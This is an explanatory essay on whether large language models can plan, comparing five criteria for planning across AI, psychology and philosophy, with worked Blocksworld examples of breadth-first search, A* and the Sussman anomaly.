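# What a system must do to count as planning

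## The dispute and the five criteria

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It is among the field's oldest problems. Classical planners are programs that search for such a sequence, given a formal description of the actions, the starting situation and the goal. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to continue text instead. These models will still write a plan when asked, whether for a wedding or for a fleet of delivery trucks. Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether this is planning.

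Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that language models cannot plan by themselves. In their view, the models are useful sources of rough knowledge about plans, but they mostly retrieve something resembling a plan from their training text, and another program has to check what they propose. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) reported a very different result in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of their 360 competition-style problems, while the best of three classical planners solved 234. Corrêa and colleagues write that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling".

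Part of the gap comes from the passage of time. Kambhampati and colleagues tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and when Corrêa and colleagues ran older models on their own problems, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved twenty. The two papers hardly disagree about the models of that period. But the new scores don't straightforwardly refute the old claim. Part of Kambhampati and colleagues' case is that a language model can guarantee neither that its plans are correct nor that it will catch the incorrect ones, and no score can establish such a guarantee. Corrêa and colleagues grant that there is no guarantee. They run every proposed plan through a checking program and count only those that pass.

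The same pattern appears in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay about reasoning in general. Kambhampati says that "we are in wondrous times" and does not deny that the newest models work, but he thinks what they do is closer to retrieval than to reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do. The two men mostly agree about the results but disagree about what a system must do to count as reasoning.

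### Blocksworld and the basic vocabulary

The standard toy problem in this literature is Blocksworld. There is a table and a handful of blocks, each with a name. Blocks stand on the table or on one another, with at most one block directly on top of any other, and the table always has room. A block with nothing on top of it is clear. The only thing one may do is take a single clear block and set it down somewhere else, either on the table or on another clear block. A problem consists of a starting arrangement and a goal arrangement. (Benchmarks usually count lifting a block and setting it down as two steps, so step counts in the literature run to twice the number of moves counted here.)

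Three blocks, A, B and C, start with C on A and B alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The order matters because putting A on B right after moving C would meet part of the goal, but A would have to come off again before B could go onto C.

This example illustrates most of the vocabulary. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here a list of what stands on what. An *action* turns one state into another and is possible only under certain conditions. For example, C can move only if it is clear. The *goal* is a condition that a state may or may not meet, and a *plan*, in the technical sense, is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Three blocks allow 13 states, five allow 501, and ten allow nearly 59 million. The largest Blocksworld problem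 that Corrêa and colleagues set had 477 blocks.

A *policy*, unlike a plan, is a rule that gives an action for every state. One policy for Blocksworld is to move a clear block to the table if it sits on another block and either it or something beneath it is out of place, and, when no such block remains, to add the next block to a tower that is correct so far. Anyone who follows this rule will reach the goal every time without thinking past the next move, though not always by the shortest route.

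A system's *world model* is whatever it uses to predict what an action will do. For blocks, the world model need contain little more than the rules above. A world model makes *look-ahead* possible, which means using information about later states to choose the present action. Noticing that A-onto-B would trap B is look-ahead along one line. *Search* is look-ahead that generates several alternatives and compares them, for instance by following both A-onto-B and B-onto-C to see which gets further. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. It reports look-ahead along a single line of play and leaves open whether the network compares several lines, which is "what one might call *search*".

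A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb, but the word can be confusing because it has two nearly opposite uses. In a classical planner, a heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, for example by counting the blocks out of place, and so steers the search toward promising states. Jenner and colleagues use the word for the alternative to look-ahead, a habit such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight purely because of how the present position looks.

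A planning method has *soundness* if every plan it returns is valid, and *completeness* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never returns anything has it. A *verifier* is a program that checks a proposed plan by stepping through the actions, testing whether the rules allow each one and whether the goal holds at the end. This is usually much easier than finding the plan. Both sides of the dispute use the same verifier, VAL, but for different purposes. For Kambhampati and colleagues, it can be part of the planner. A language model in a loop with VAL returns only valid plans, although the combination is complete only if the model eventually proposes the right candidates. Corrêa and colleagues instead use VAL outside the planner, to check the plans it returns.

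### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, a simple procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Nothing in this procedure obviously looks ahead, yet the output often stays coherent over long stretches. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) starts from this puzzle. Each token also takes about the same time to produce, however hard the question, and Kambhampati and colleagues took this as a sign that the model is not doing principled reasoning on its own. That argument is complicated by *reasoning models*, which are language models trained further to write a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before answering. The trace goes back in as input, so the model can spend more steps on one problem than on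 another. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1 about a week after its release and treated it as a new kind of model.

### Five criteria

Five different criteria for planning appear in this literature. Few authors state them as definitions, and several rely on more than one, so the researchers cited below as relying on a criterion would not necessarily endorse it.

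According to the *search criterion*, a system plans only if it considers possible future actions and compares where they lead. The intuition comes from the difference between working something out and acting from habit. Someone who has built the same tower a hundred times reaches for C without considering anything, and calling that planning seems odd, even when it succeeds. *What's the Plan?* (2024), whose experiments predate reasoning models, relies on this criterion when it identifies the lack of search and world-modelling abilities as the fundamental issue in applying language models to planning tasks.

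The *guarantee criterion* holds that a system plans only if its method is sound and complete. The rationale is that a plausible suggestion is enough when mistakes do no harm, but when nobody can undo a wrong step, a sequence of actions that merely looks right is only a guess. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) count soundness and completeness among the most important properties of an algorithm and criticize recent methods of planning with language models for abandoning both. One could accept this engineering criticism and still call the unsound methods planning. Kambhampati and colleagues come closer to the criterion when, after arguing that the models guarantee nothing, they ask why so many papers claim that the models plan.

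Under the *generalization criterion*, a system plans only if it solves problems unlike those it has encountered before. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, and small Blocksworld problems are common in textbooks, so a model that prints the right three moves may be reciting them. Valmeekam and colleagues apply the criterion by obfuscating problems, which replaces meaningful names with arbitrary ones and leaves the structure unchanged, and by giving the models bigger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks instead of 3 to 5. It is unclear how much a problem must differ from earlier ones to count, since a renamed problem may be quite strange to a language model but is the same problem for a classical planner.

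On the *goal criterion*, a system plans if a represented goal causes and orders the steps that lead to it. Moving C to the table meets this criterion if the system does it because A has to move later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a version for planning inside a language model's activations, where no written plan appears. An internal representation of a word must cause the model both to produce that word later and to produce earlier words that fit it. Their simplest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" is coming. If the representation of "accountant" causes the model to produce both "an" and "accountant", the model is planning in their sense. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar pair of requirements. Neither definition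 requires search, and the planned word can be very close by, which may seem too little to call a plan.

The *success criterion* is the most permissive about method. A system plans if it reliably produces valid plans, however it does so. This view is natural for someone who needs the packages delivered, and one can test it without looking inside the system. Corrêa and colleagues use this criterion when they measure coverage, the number of test problems for which a system finds a valid plan. They say on that basis that the best language models "might finally be able to plan".

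### Conditions and evidence

There is a logical difference in how these criteria work. The search, guarantee and generalization criteria say "only if". Each states a necessary condition, something a system must have in order to plan, and a system that has it might still fail to plan for some other reason. The goal and success criteria say "if", and so state sufficient conditions. Meeting one of them is enough, while missing it leaves the matter open. (In Blocksworld, A must be clear before it can go onto B. That is necessary and not sufficient, because B has to be clear as well.)

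One person can consistently hold that several conditions are necessary for planning. But a researcher who thinks success is enough can disagree with one who requires a guarantee, because a system might succeed without a guarantee. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to be such a system by Corrêa and colleagues' account, if 245 out of 360 counts as reliable. The goal and search criteria could lead to a similar disagreement, since a model could choose "an" because of "accountant" without ever comparing "accountant" with another word.

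A criterion for planning is also different from evidence of planning. A criterion states what it takes to plan, while evidence gives us reason to think that a particular system meets it. If a model solves Blocksworld problems but fails when the names change, the failure can count under the generalization criterion as a direct failure to plan, at least on those problems. Under the search criterion, it only suggests that the model didn't search. A search through the states wouldn't depend on what the blocks are called, but the model might have searched and still made mistakes because of the unfamiliar words.

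The distinction matters for research on the insides of models, which often uses probes, small programs trained to read information out of a network's activations. A probe can sometimes tell which word a model will produce several words later, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this does not establish planning. A probe could easily predict the later outputs of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though continuing that series requires no planning. A network can also contain information that has no effect on its output. Their definition therefore requires causal evidence, which researchers can get, for example, by altering the representation and observing how the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* similarly distinguishes representations that are merely compatible with planning from places in the network that causally drive the output. It reports that some models carry the relevant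 information at a line break without relying on it there.

Coverage can also be evidence of something beyond the problems solved. Corrêa and colleagues write that strong performance across varied domains signals "genuine reasoning ability rather than simply task memorization". If that is why the score matters, their position is closer to the generalization criterion than their counting of solved problems would suggest.

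There is some reason to doubt that such scores track a single ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 questions about planning problems to three families of language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and analysed the answers with statistical models from educational testing. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two separate abilities, in which the chance of a correct answer is

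p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, and the second as judging whether a state is reachable and which facts must hold at some point in every plan, as "A is clear" must in the three-block problem. Larger models and longer reasoning traces improved the first ability and left the second roughly unchanged. These models are small by 2026 standards, and most of the questions cover parts of a planning problem rather than a whole plan, so the result may not carry over to the systems that Corrêa and colleagues tested.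 Still, an average score on such a test can rise a good deal while one ability barely improves.

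## What planning means in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy

Artificial intelligence, psychology and the philosophy of action each defined planning decades before language models existed, but their definitions describe different things. A day of errands illustrates the differences.

Maya leaves home at ten on Monday morning and wants to catch the 5:30 train to her sister's. Before that she has to post a parcel, collect a prescription, withdraw some cash and fetch a coat from the cleaner, who takes only cash. The post office closes at one. The prescription won't be ready until three. Each errand takes half an hour including the walk, and getting to the station takes another half hour.

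With no constraints, Maya could do the four errands in 24 orders. Cash has to come before the coat, which rules out half of them, and the parcel has to come before the prescription, which rules out half of the rest. Six orders remain, and she reaches the station by five with any of them.

### Artificial intelligence: a problem and its solution

*Automated Planning* (2004), a standard textbook by Malik Ghallab, Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso, defines planning as explicit deliberation that chooses and organizes actions by anticipating their outcomes, in order to achieve stated objectives. On this definition, Maya is planning when she sits at the kitchen table, notices that waiting for the prescription would make her too late for the post office, and moves the parcel higher on the list. She would still have planned if an injury then kept her from running the errands.

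The formal version describes the problem and leaves the deliberation out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, define a planning task as a tuple

⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and G the set of goal states. The transition function γ gives the state that results from an action, and is undefined where the action is impossible. If a state records the time and the errands done so far, then γ(s, fetch coat) is undefined for every state s in which Maya has no cash. In this notation, a plan a₁, …, a_T is valid if each step s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) is defined and the last state is in G. For Maya, G contains the states in which she is on the train with all four errands done.

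*Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same tuple, with a cost for each action. It also lists the assumptions behind the tuple, including that the starting state is known, the effects of actions are certain and actions take no time. Maya's actions do take time, but including the clock in the state works around that assumption. If the queue at the pharmacy were unpredictable, she would need probabilistic planning, one of several extensions that drop an assumption.

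The tuple doesn't specify how to find the plan. Any of the six orders is a solution, whether Maya worked it out, copied it from her husband or picked it at random. Katz and colleagues point to a subfield, generalized planning, that looks for policies that solve every problem of a kind without search, like the Blocksworld rule described earlier. But they warn against drawing conclusions about planning as a whole from problems this easy.

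Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, has a broader definition. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count as planning any computation that takes a model of the environment and uses it to produce or improve a policy. Suppose that on Sunday evening Maya lists every state her Monday could be in, and gives each a value v(s), which is 1 for the goal states and 0 for all others. She then goes through the other states repeatedly and applies the rule

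v(s) ← max over available actions a of v(γ(s, a))

so that each state becomes worth as much as the best state she can reach from it in one step. (A state with no available actions stays at 0.) The 1s spread backwards from the train. When nothing changes any more, the states worth 1 are exactly those from which she can still do everything. For each of them she writes down an action that leads to another state worth 1, and since the clock only moves forward, she can't go round in circles.

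On Monday, Maya looks up her state in the table and takes the action listed there. She anticipates nothing that day, but she planned on Sunday, in Sutton and Barto's sense. She could also have learned the same table by trial and error, over years of missing trains. She would then have used no model, so by their definition she would not have planned.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that reinforcement learning researchers use "planning" for computations with a model both during training and when an agent makes a decision. Bush, Chung and colleagues use the word only for the second case, in which an agent forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and lets them influence its actions. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's definition isn't limited to decision time, but Maya on Monday isn't deliberating by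 that definition either.

### Psychology: from control of behaviour to simulation

In 1960, when many psychologists still explained behaviour as chains of responses to stimuli, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. They defined a plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order of a sequence of operations, and they compared it to a computer program. Their basic unit was a feedback loop called test-operate-test-exit, or TOTE. The organism tests whether things are as they should be. If they aren't, it acts to change them and tests again, and it leaves the loop when the test succeeds.

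Fetching the coat is one such loop. Maya tests whether she has the coat, finds that she doesn't, and starts to operate. The operation contains a smaller loop, in which she tests whether she has cash and withdraws some if she doesn't. The whole day is one large loop that ends when she is on the train with her errands done. In this theory, the plan is what keeps her steps in order. That plan could be a routine she learned as a child, since Miller, Galanter and Pribram counted habits and even instincts as plans. A loop that only compares the present with how it should be needs no look-ahead.

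But something still has to put the loops in the right order. If Maya started with the prescription, she would stand in the pharmacy testing and retesting until three, and the post office would close before she got out. Miller, Galanter and Pribram treated forming a plan as a separate topic from executing it.

Much of today's research on human planning is about that formation. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as making a decision by mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. On this definition, Maya hasn't finished planning when she finds an order that works, because she still has to compare it with the others.

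Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the pharmacist keeps her an extra hour. If she has fetched the coat in the morning, she still reaches the station at five. If she has left both the cash and the coat until after the pharmacy, she arrives at six and misses the train. If catching the train is worth 100 to her and a freer morning is worth 5, leaving the coat until the afternoon has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 5 = 95. Fetching it in the morning has a value of 100, so she should do that. If the chance of a delay were only one in fifty, the afternoon would be worth 103, and she should leave the coat until then. In the deterministic problem, either order was a good plan.

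The number of possible courses of action grows quickly with the number of steps. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that K options at each of N steps give Kᴺ sequences. A list of errands allows fewer sequences because each errand is done only once, but twelve errands can still be done in about 479 million orders. If planning meant simulating every possible course of action, people could hardly ever do it, so the definition only makes sense if comparing a few of them is enough.

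People often simulate when they have to choose, but Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that they also simulate when a reward arrives or while resting between trials of an experiment. Maya's Sunday evening could also count as planning in this sense.

### Philosophy: a commitment

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), starts from the fact that people make decisions in advance. For example, on Saturday Maya may want both to visit her sister on Monday evening and to spend that evening quietly at home. She can reasonably have both desires, but once she decides to go, she treats the question as closed and bases her later thinking on that decision. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes this as a filter, contrasting an agent that would reconsider every possible action at every moment with one that considers its options in light of what it already intends.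 Deciding in advance is useful because people have limited time to think and because others need to know what they will do, as Maya's sister does in order to buy food for two.

Plans in this sense are usually partial. On Saturday, Maya decides to take the train but does not yet plan the errands. Plans are also hierarchical, since she withdraws the cash to fetch the coat, and fetches the coat to have it on the trip. She can change the lower parts of the plan without giving up the higher ones.

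Bratman thinks that rational planners must meet three demands. Their plans must be *consistent* with each other and with what they believe. When a colleague suggests a drink at five on Monday, Maya says no without weighing the drink against the visit, because she can't do both. Their plans must also have *means-end coherence*, so planners must fill in the necessary steps in time. If Maya knows she needs cash to get the coat, she has to decide at some point how to get the cash. Finally, plans should have a certain *stability*. Maya has reason to reconsider the visit if her train is cancelled, but not if it drizzles.

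In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned parts of this into a formal logic that treats intention as choice plus commitment. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the roles that intentions play in the logic. An agent with an intention has the problem of finding a means, and it keeps track of whether its attempts are succeeding. It need not intend the side effects it expects. Maya, for example, expects the walking to wear down her shoes. A detailed enough final state would include the worn shoes along with the coat, but she doesn't intend to wear them down. If she got a lift, she wouldn't walk round the block to make up for it.

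Now suppose Maya works out all six orders as a puzzle, without intending to go anywhere. She has solved the planning problem, but she can accept the drink at five without inconsistency, has no reason to buy a ticket, and can forget her answer by lunch. Bratman uses "plan" to mean the state of mind of someone who plans to do something, not a procedure they happen to know. In his sense, neither Maya nor a journey-planning app has a plan, however good the app's routes are.

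The reverse can also happen. Maya's sister phones and asks, "Monday, as usual?", and Maya says yes without comparing the visit with anything else. From then on she turns down drinks, remembers to buy a ticket and ignores the drizzle. This can be a plan in Bratman's sense, because his account is mainly about what an intention does once a person has it. She will normally have to look ahead a little afterwards to work out how to get there, but it may be enough that one workable way occurs to her.

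### Commitment in language models

AI researchers took up Bratman's account early. They built belief-desire-intention agents, programs that represent all three explicitly. *Proactive AI* (2026) proposes something similar for language-model chatbots that can send messages unprompted. The system represents the messages it is due to send and the occasions for reconsidering them, and it has rules for handling them when something new comes up. This gives the system both persistence and a way to revise, but its designers built these in.

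A harder question is whether anything like an intention arises in a language model by itself. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, examines this in his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?*, and explained his reasoning in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*. He starts from five properties that philosophers associate with intentions:

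- They direct behaviour towards making something true, whereas beliefs describe what is true already.
- They can concern the near or the distant future.
- They can be more or less abstract.
- They involve commitment, both in settling between conflicting desires and in resisting reconsideration.
- They feed into further planning, by calling for means and by filtering out incompatible intentions.

One of Williams's candidates is the *function vector*. Given "rich, poor, young, old, up", a language model will continue with "down", and Eric Todd and colleagues found an internal representation that plays an important part in this. When they inserted it while the model was processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare". The representation seems to stand for the task of finding opposites and to cause the model to perform it. His other candidate is the representation of a rhyme word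 that becomes active before the model has written any of the line.

Williams considers the result mixed. He thinks the case is fairly strong for abstraction, reach into the future and planning, and weakest for commitment. Even the directing role is complicated, because on some theories a representation has the function of directing behaviour only if it was selected for doing so. A language model's basic training rewards predicting the next word of existing texts, so the representation's power to direct what the model writes might be a side effect. Stability is hard to test over a single line of verse, because nothing arises that would give the model a reason to reconsider.

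*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a stricter version of this kind of method, in which researchers should classify an internal state as a belief, desire or intention if it has the characteristic features of that one and neither of the others. This method might not classify a state with four of the five properties on Williams's list, while Williams would say that the state resembles an intention in some respects and not in others. In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page summarizes, he and five co-authors are more optimistic. They argue that three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for being the author of an artwork may all arise in at least some generative models.

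Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at behaviour. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programming tools, often write a list of steps and then follow it. They break a large objective into smaller ones, run tests, and try again when a plan fails. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if these best explain what it does. On this view, it is natural to call the agent's current list of steps an intention.

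Goldstein and Levinstein also give several reasons for doubt. The agent's goals come from a user's prompt, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt. They think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that a language model has beliefs and desires, because a slight change to a question can produce very different behaviour.

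On Bratman's account, these objections differ a lot in strength. The source of the goal hardly matters, since Maya's errands would be no less planned if her boss had sent her on them. A lack of memory between sessions limits how far ahead an agent can commit itself, but a commitment that lasts an afternoon may still be a commitment. Instability is the most serious objection, because a plan that disappears when someone rephrases a question doesn't do what plans are for. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies. Each session might involve a separate agent with its own stable goals, or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie the varying behaviour. They leave the matter open.

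Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four language models, with various prompts and supporting software, 50 tasks in plain English and checked every action against a hidden formal model. When a model had to write the whole plan in advance, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When it had to act step by step, with a single impossible action ending the run, the best result was 40%. In principle, acting should be no harder. They prove that an agent with a large enough budget of steps can read the task, work out the complete plan internally and carry it out, doing at least as well as the written plan would have done. But the agents they tested mostly acted without checking the current state, and most of their failed runs ended with an impossible action. So a model that can write a good plan when asked won't necessarily make one and follow it when left to act.

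Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems recognized this in under 10% of the runs. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues connect this to Cohen and Levesque's work, in which a rational agent drops an intention once it believes that the goal is out of reach. The systems may not have noticed that no plan existed, so the result doesn't show that they stubbornly pursued goals they believed were out of reach. A stronger model might also do much better. Results varied more between models than between prompting methods, and one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was a low-cost model that was well behind the frontier by October 2026.

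### What this means for the five criteria

Treating planning as a problem to solve supports the success criterion, because a system that reliably returns one of Maya's six orders has done all that the formal problem requires. The AI tradition also somewhat supports the generalization criterion, since Katz and colleagues describe the field's achievement as software that can solve previously unseen planning problems. The tradition supports the guarantee criterion less than one might expect. None of the definitions above mentions soundness or completeness. Katz and colleagues do say that planning algorithms have historically been sound, but they call the STRIPS algorithm of the early 1970s a powerful planner even though it was incomplete.

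If planning is a process of simulation, a correct answer isn't enough to show that a system has planned. Kuperwajs and colleagues' definition is very close to the search criterion, and so is Ghallab, Nau and Traverso's, since choosing between actions by their outcomes normally involves comparing at least two. Sutton and Barto require only that the system use a model at some point. Simulation is also linked to the generalization criterion, because, as Kuperwajs and colleagues observe, it can find good actions even from states a person has never been in, while habits depend on earlier experience. Success on unfamiliar problems is therefore some evidence of simulation, and some people who insist on using new problems as tests may really be testing for search.

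The goal criterion fits Miller, Galanter and Pribram best, because their plans control the order of steps and can do so without any comparison of alternatives. It covers only part of Bratman's account. A language model meets the goal criterion if a representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an". Bratman's account also requires that the representation rule out incompatible continuations and persist when an alternative becomes more attractive. None of the five criteria covers these requirements. For example, Maya could meet the search, guarantee, generalization and success criteria at her kitchen table without intending to go anywhere.

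## A classical planner and what its guarantees cover

Nobody in the dispute doubts that classical planners plan, so they are a good first test of the criteria. One of the simplest kinds uses *breadth-first search*, which tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on until one reaches the goal. The three-block problem from the beginning is small enough to solve this way by hand. C stands on A, B is alone on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

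The planner first needs a description of the actions it can take. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) use a version of Blocksworld with one kind of action, move(x, y, z), which takes block x from y and puts it on z, where x, y and z are all different.

- Preconditions: x is on y, x is clear, and z is either the table or a clear block.
- Effects: x is on z and no longer on y. If y is a block, it becomes clear. If z is a block, it stops being clear.

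A isn't clear at the start, so only B and C can move. The three legal first moves are C to the table, C onto B, and B onto C.

Breadth-first search keeps a queue of states to explore and a record of every state it has seen. It takes the first state in the queue, generates every state one move away, discards those it has seen before and puts the rest at the back of the queue. The table below shows the result. Towers are written from top to bottom, so C/A means C is on A.

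| Moves from the start | States reached for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | C/A and B |
| 1 | A, B and C all on the table; C/B and A; B/C/A |
| 2 | A/B and C; A/C and B; B/A and C; B/C and A; A/C/B |
| 3 | C/A/B; B/A/C; C/B/A; A/B/C |

The search reached the goal, A/B/C, from the state with B/C and A alone, and it reached that state from the one with all three blocks on the table. In order, the plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. This is the only one of the 31 legal three-move sequences from the start that reaches the goal.

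### Why solving the parts separately goes wrong

The goal has two parts, so a planner might try to achieve them one at a time. If it starts by putting A on B, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C, as mentioned earlier. This takes five moves in total.

Putting B on C first is worse. The planner can do this immediately, but A is then at the bottom of a tower of three. To free A, the planner has to take B off C, which undoes the part it just achieved. If it keeps repairing whichever part is broken, it needs seven moves in total. A planner that never undoes a finished part gets stuck whichever part it starts with.

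This is the *Sussman anomaly*. Gupta and Nau credit Allen Brown with the problem and Gerald Sussman with popularizing it. The three-move plan avoids the trouble by interleaving work on the two parts of the goal. The first move clears A so that it can go on B, the second puts B on C, and the third puts A on B.

The anomaly is a problem for one way of planning, and other methods handle it easily. Breadth-first search compares each whole state with the whole goal, so it never commits to one part of the goal. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991) describes another remedy, counting a block as in its final position only if every block beneath it is too. While B is on the table, it is not in its final position, so A shouldn't go onto it yet.

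### What breadth-first search guarantees

Breadth-first search is sound because it extends a sequence only with legal actions and returns a sequence only when the resulting state meets the goal. This assumes the program has no bugs.

It is also complete if the number of states is finite. Suppose some plan exists and passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The search starts with s₀. Whenever it explores one of these states, it adds the next one to the queue, unless that state has been added before. Since there are finitely many states and each enters the queue at most once, the search eventually explores every state in the queue. So it must reach s_T, unless it finds another goal state first. The plan it returns is as short as possible, because it explores every state n moves from s₀ before any state n + 1 moves away.

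Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, also requires a complete algorithm to stop if there is no solution. Given the impossible goal of A on B and B on A, breadth-first search finds no new states after the 13th and reports that no plan exists. Without a record of the states it has seen, it would move the same blocks back and forth indefinitely.

The method's weakness is the number of states. Ten blocks allow 58,941,091 states, and Helmert gives 588,633,468,315,403,843 for eighteen in the 2026 edition of the course. (These counts assume the single move action. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, treats lifting and setting down as separate actions, so three blocks allow 22 states instead of 13, because a robot hand may be holding one.) At 100,000 states a second, a program could visit every state of the ten-block problem in about ten minutes, but the eighteen-block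 problem would take more than 180,000 years.

Breadth-first search also runs out of memory. Helmert estimates that using it to solve Rubik's cube, with about 13 new positions per turn and a typical solution of 18 turns, would take 38 million years at the same speed and billions of terabytes of memory. The search is still complete, but it would take too long and need too much memory to be usable.

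### Heuristics and the difficulty of planning

Most of the states that breadth-first search explores have nothing to do with the goal. With ten blocks on the table there are 90 possible first moves, and it treats them all alike. A heuristic lets the planner try the promising ones first. The well-known algorithm A* always explores the state with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves made so far and h is the heuristic's estimate of the number still needed.

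Let h be the number of blocks that are not in their final position. All three start out of place, so h = 3. Moving C to the table lowers h to 2, while the other two possible first moves leave it at 3, so the planner explores the state with C on the table next. Moving B onto C then lowers h to 1, and moving A onto B lowers it to 0. A* explores three states before it finds the goal, while breadth-first search explores at least five. The saving is much greater in large problems. Because every misplaced block must move at least once, h never overestimates the number of moves left, which guarantees that A* still returns a shortest plan.

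A worse heuristic would count the parts of the goal that are not yet true. It would rank moving B onto C as the best first move, because that achieves one part immediately, and so lead the planner into the Sussman anomaly. The planner would explore that tower, find that the only move is to take B off again, and return to the other states in its queue. In a finite problem, a bad heuristic slows the search but does not make it incomplete.

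Planners can also give up the guarantee of finding a shortest plan in exchange for speed, while keeping their other guarantees. *Heuristic Search Planner 2.0* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) describes a planner that multiplies its heuristic h by a weight W. With W = 2 it finds plans faster, but they may be up to twice as long as the shortest one if h never overestimates.

No heuristic is likely to make every planning problem easy. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied problems in which a finite list of facts, each true or false, describes the state. He proved that deciding whether such a problem has any plan at all is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, if it may take as long as it likes. (A "moderate" amount is one that grows no faster than some fixed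 power of the size of the problem.)

The first half of the proof shows that a moderate amount of memory is enough. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions, which may still be far too many to write down. But to find out whether N actions are enough to get from one state to another, a program can try every state as a halfway point and check whether N/2 actions are enough for each half. It then splits the halves in the same way until only single actions are left to check. This takes about n rounds of halving, and the program only has to store a state or two for each round, although it may run for a very long time.

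In the second half, Bylander shows that any computation that fits in a moderate amount of memory can be rewritten as a planning problem whose actions correspond to the computer's steps. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore also work for all of these computations. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although this is unproven. The result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

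It concerns planning problems in general, though, and particular kinds can be much easier. Blocksworld is one of these.

### A rule with guarantees and no search

One can solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. In the three-block problem, this means moving C to the table, B onto C and A onto B, which is the same plan that breadth-first search found. This method is sound because each move is legal and the last one completes the goal. It is complete because any possible arrangement can be built from the bottom up. It also works without search, since it never considers alternative moves.

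According to Gupta and Nau, the rule needs at most 2m moves for m blocks. Its plans can still be much longer than necessary. Suppose 99 blocks already form the right tower and the hundredth only has to go on top. The shortest plan has one move, but the rule takes the tower apart and rebuilds it, which takes 197 moves.

The obvious improvement is to leave alone any block already in its final position, as the Blocksworld policy described earlier does. If q of the m blocks are already in place, any plan must move each of the other m − q at least once. The improved rule moves each of them at most twice, once to the table and once into place, so its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest.

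Closing the rest of the gap is hard. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is A on D and C on B. A can't go to its place because C is in the way, and C can't go to its place because A is. Gupta and Nau call this a *deadlock*. One of the two has to wait on the table, so the shortest plan has three moves although only two blocks are out of place. In general the length of the shortest plan is

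m − q + r

where r is the smallest number of extra moves that resolves all the deadlocks. In a large problem many deadlocks can overlap, and moving one block aside may resolve several of them. Choosing the best blocks to move aside makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The Sussman anomaly contains no deadlock, so despite its fame it is one of the easy problems.

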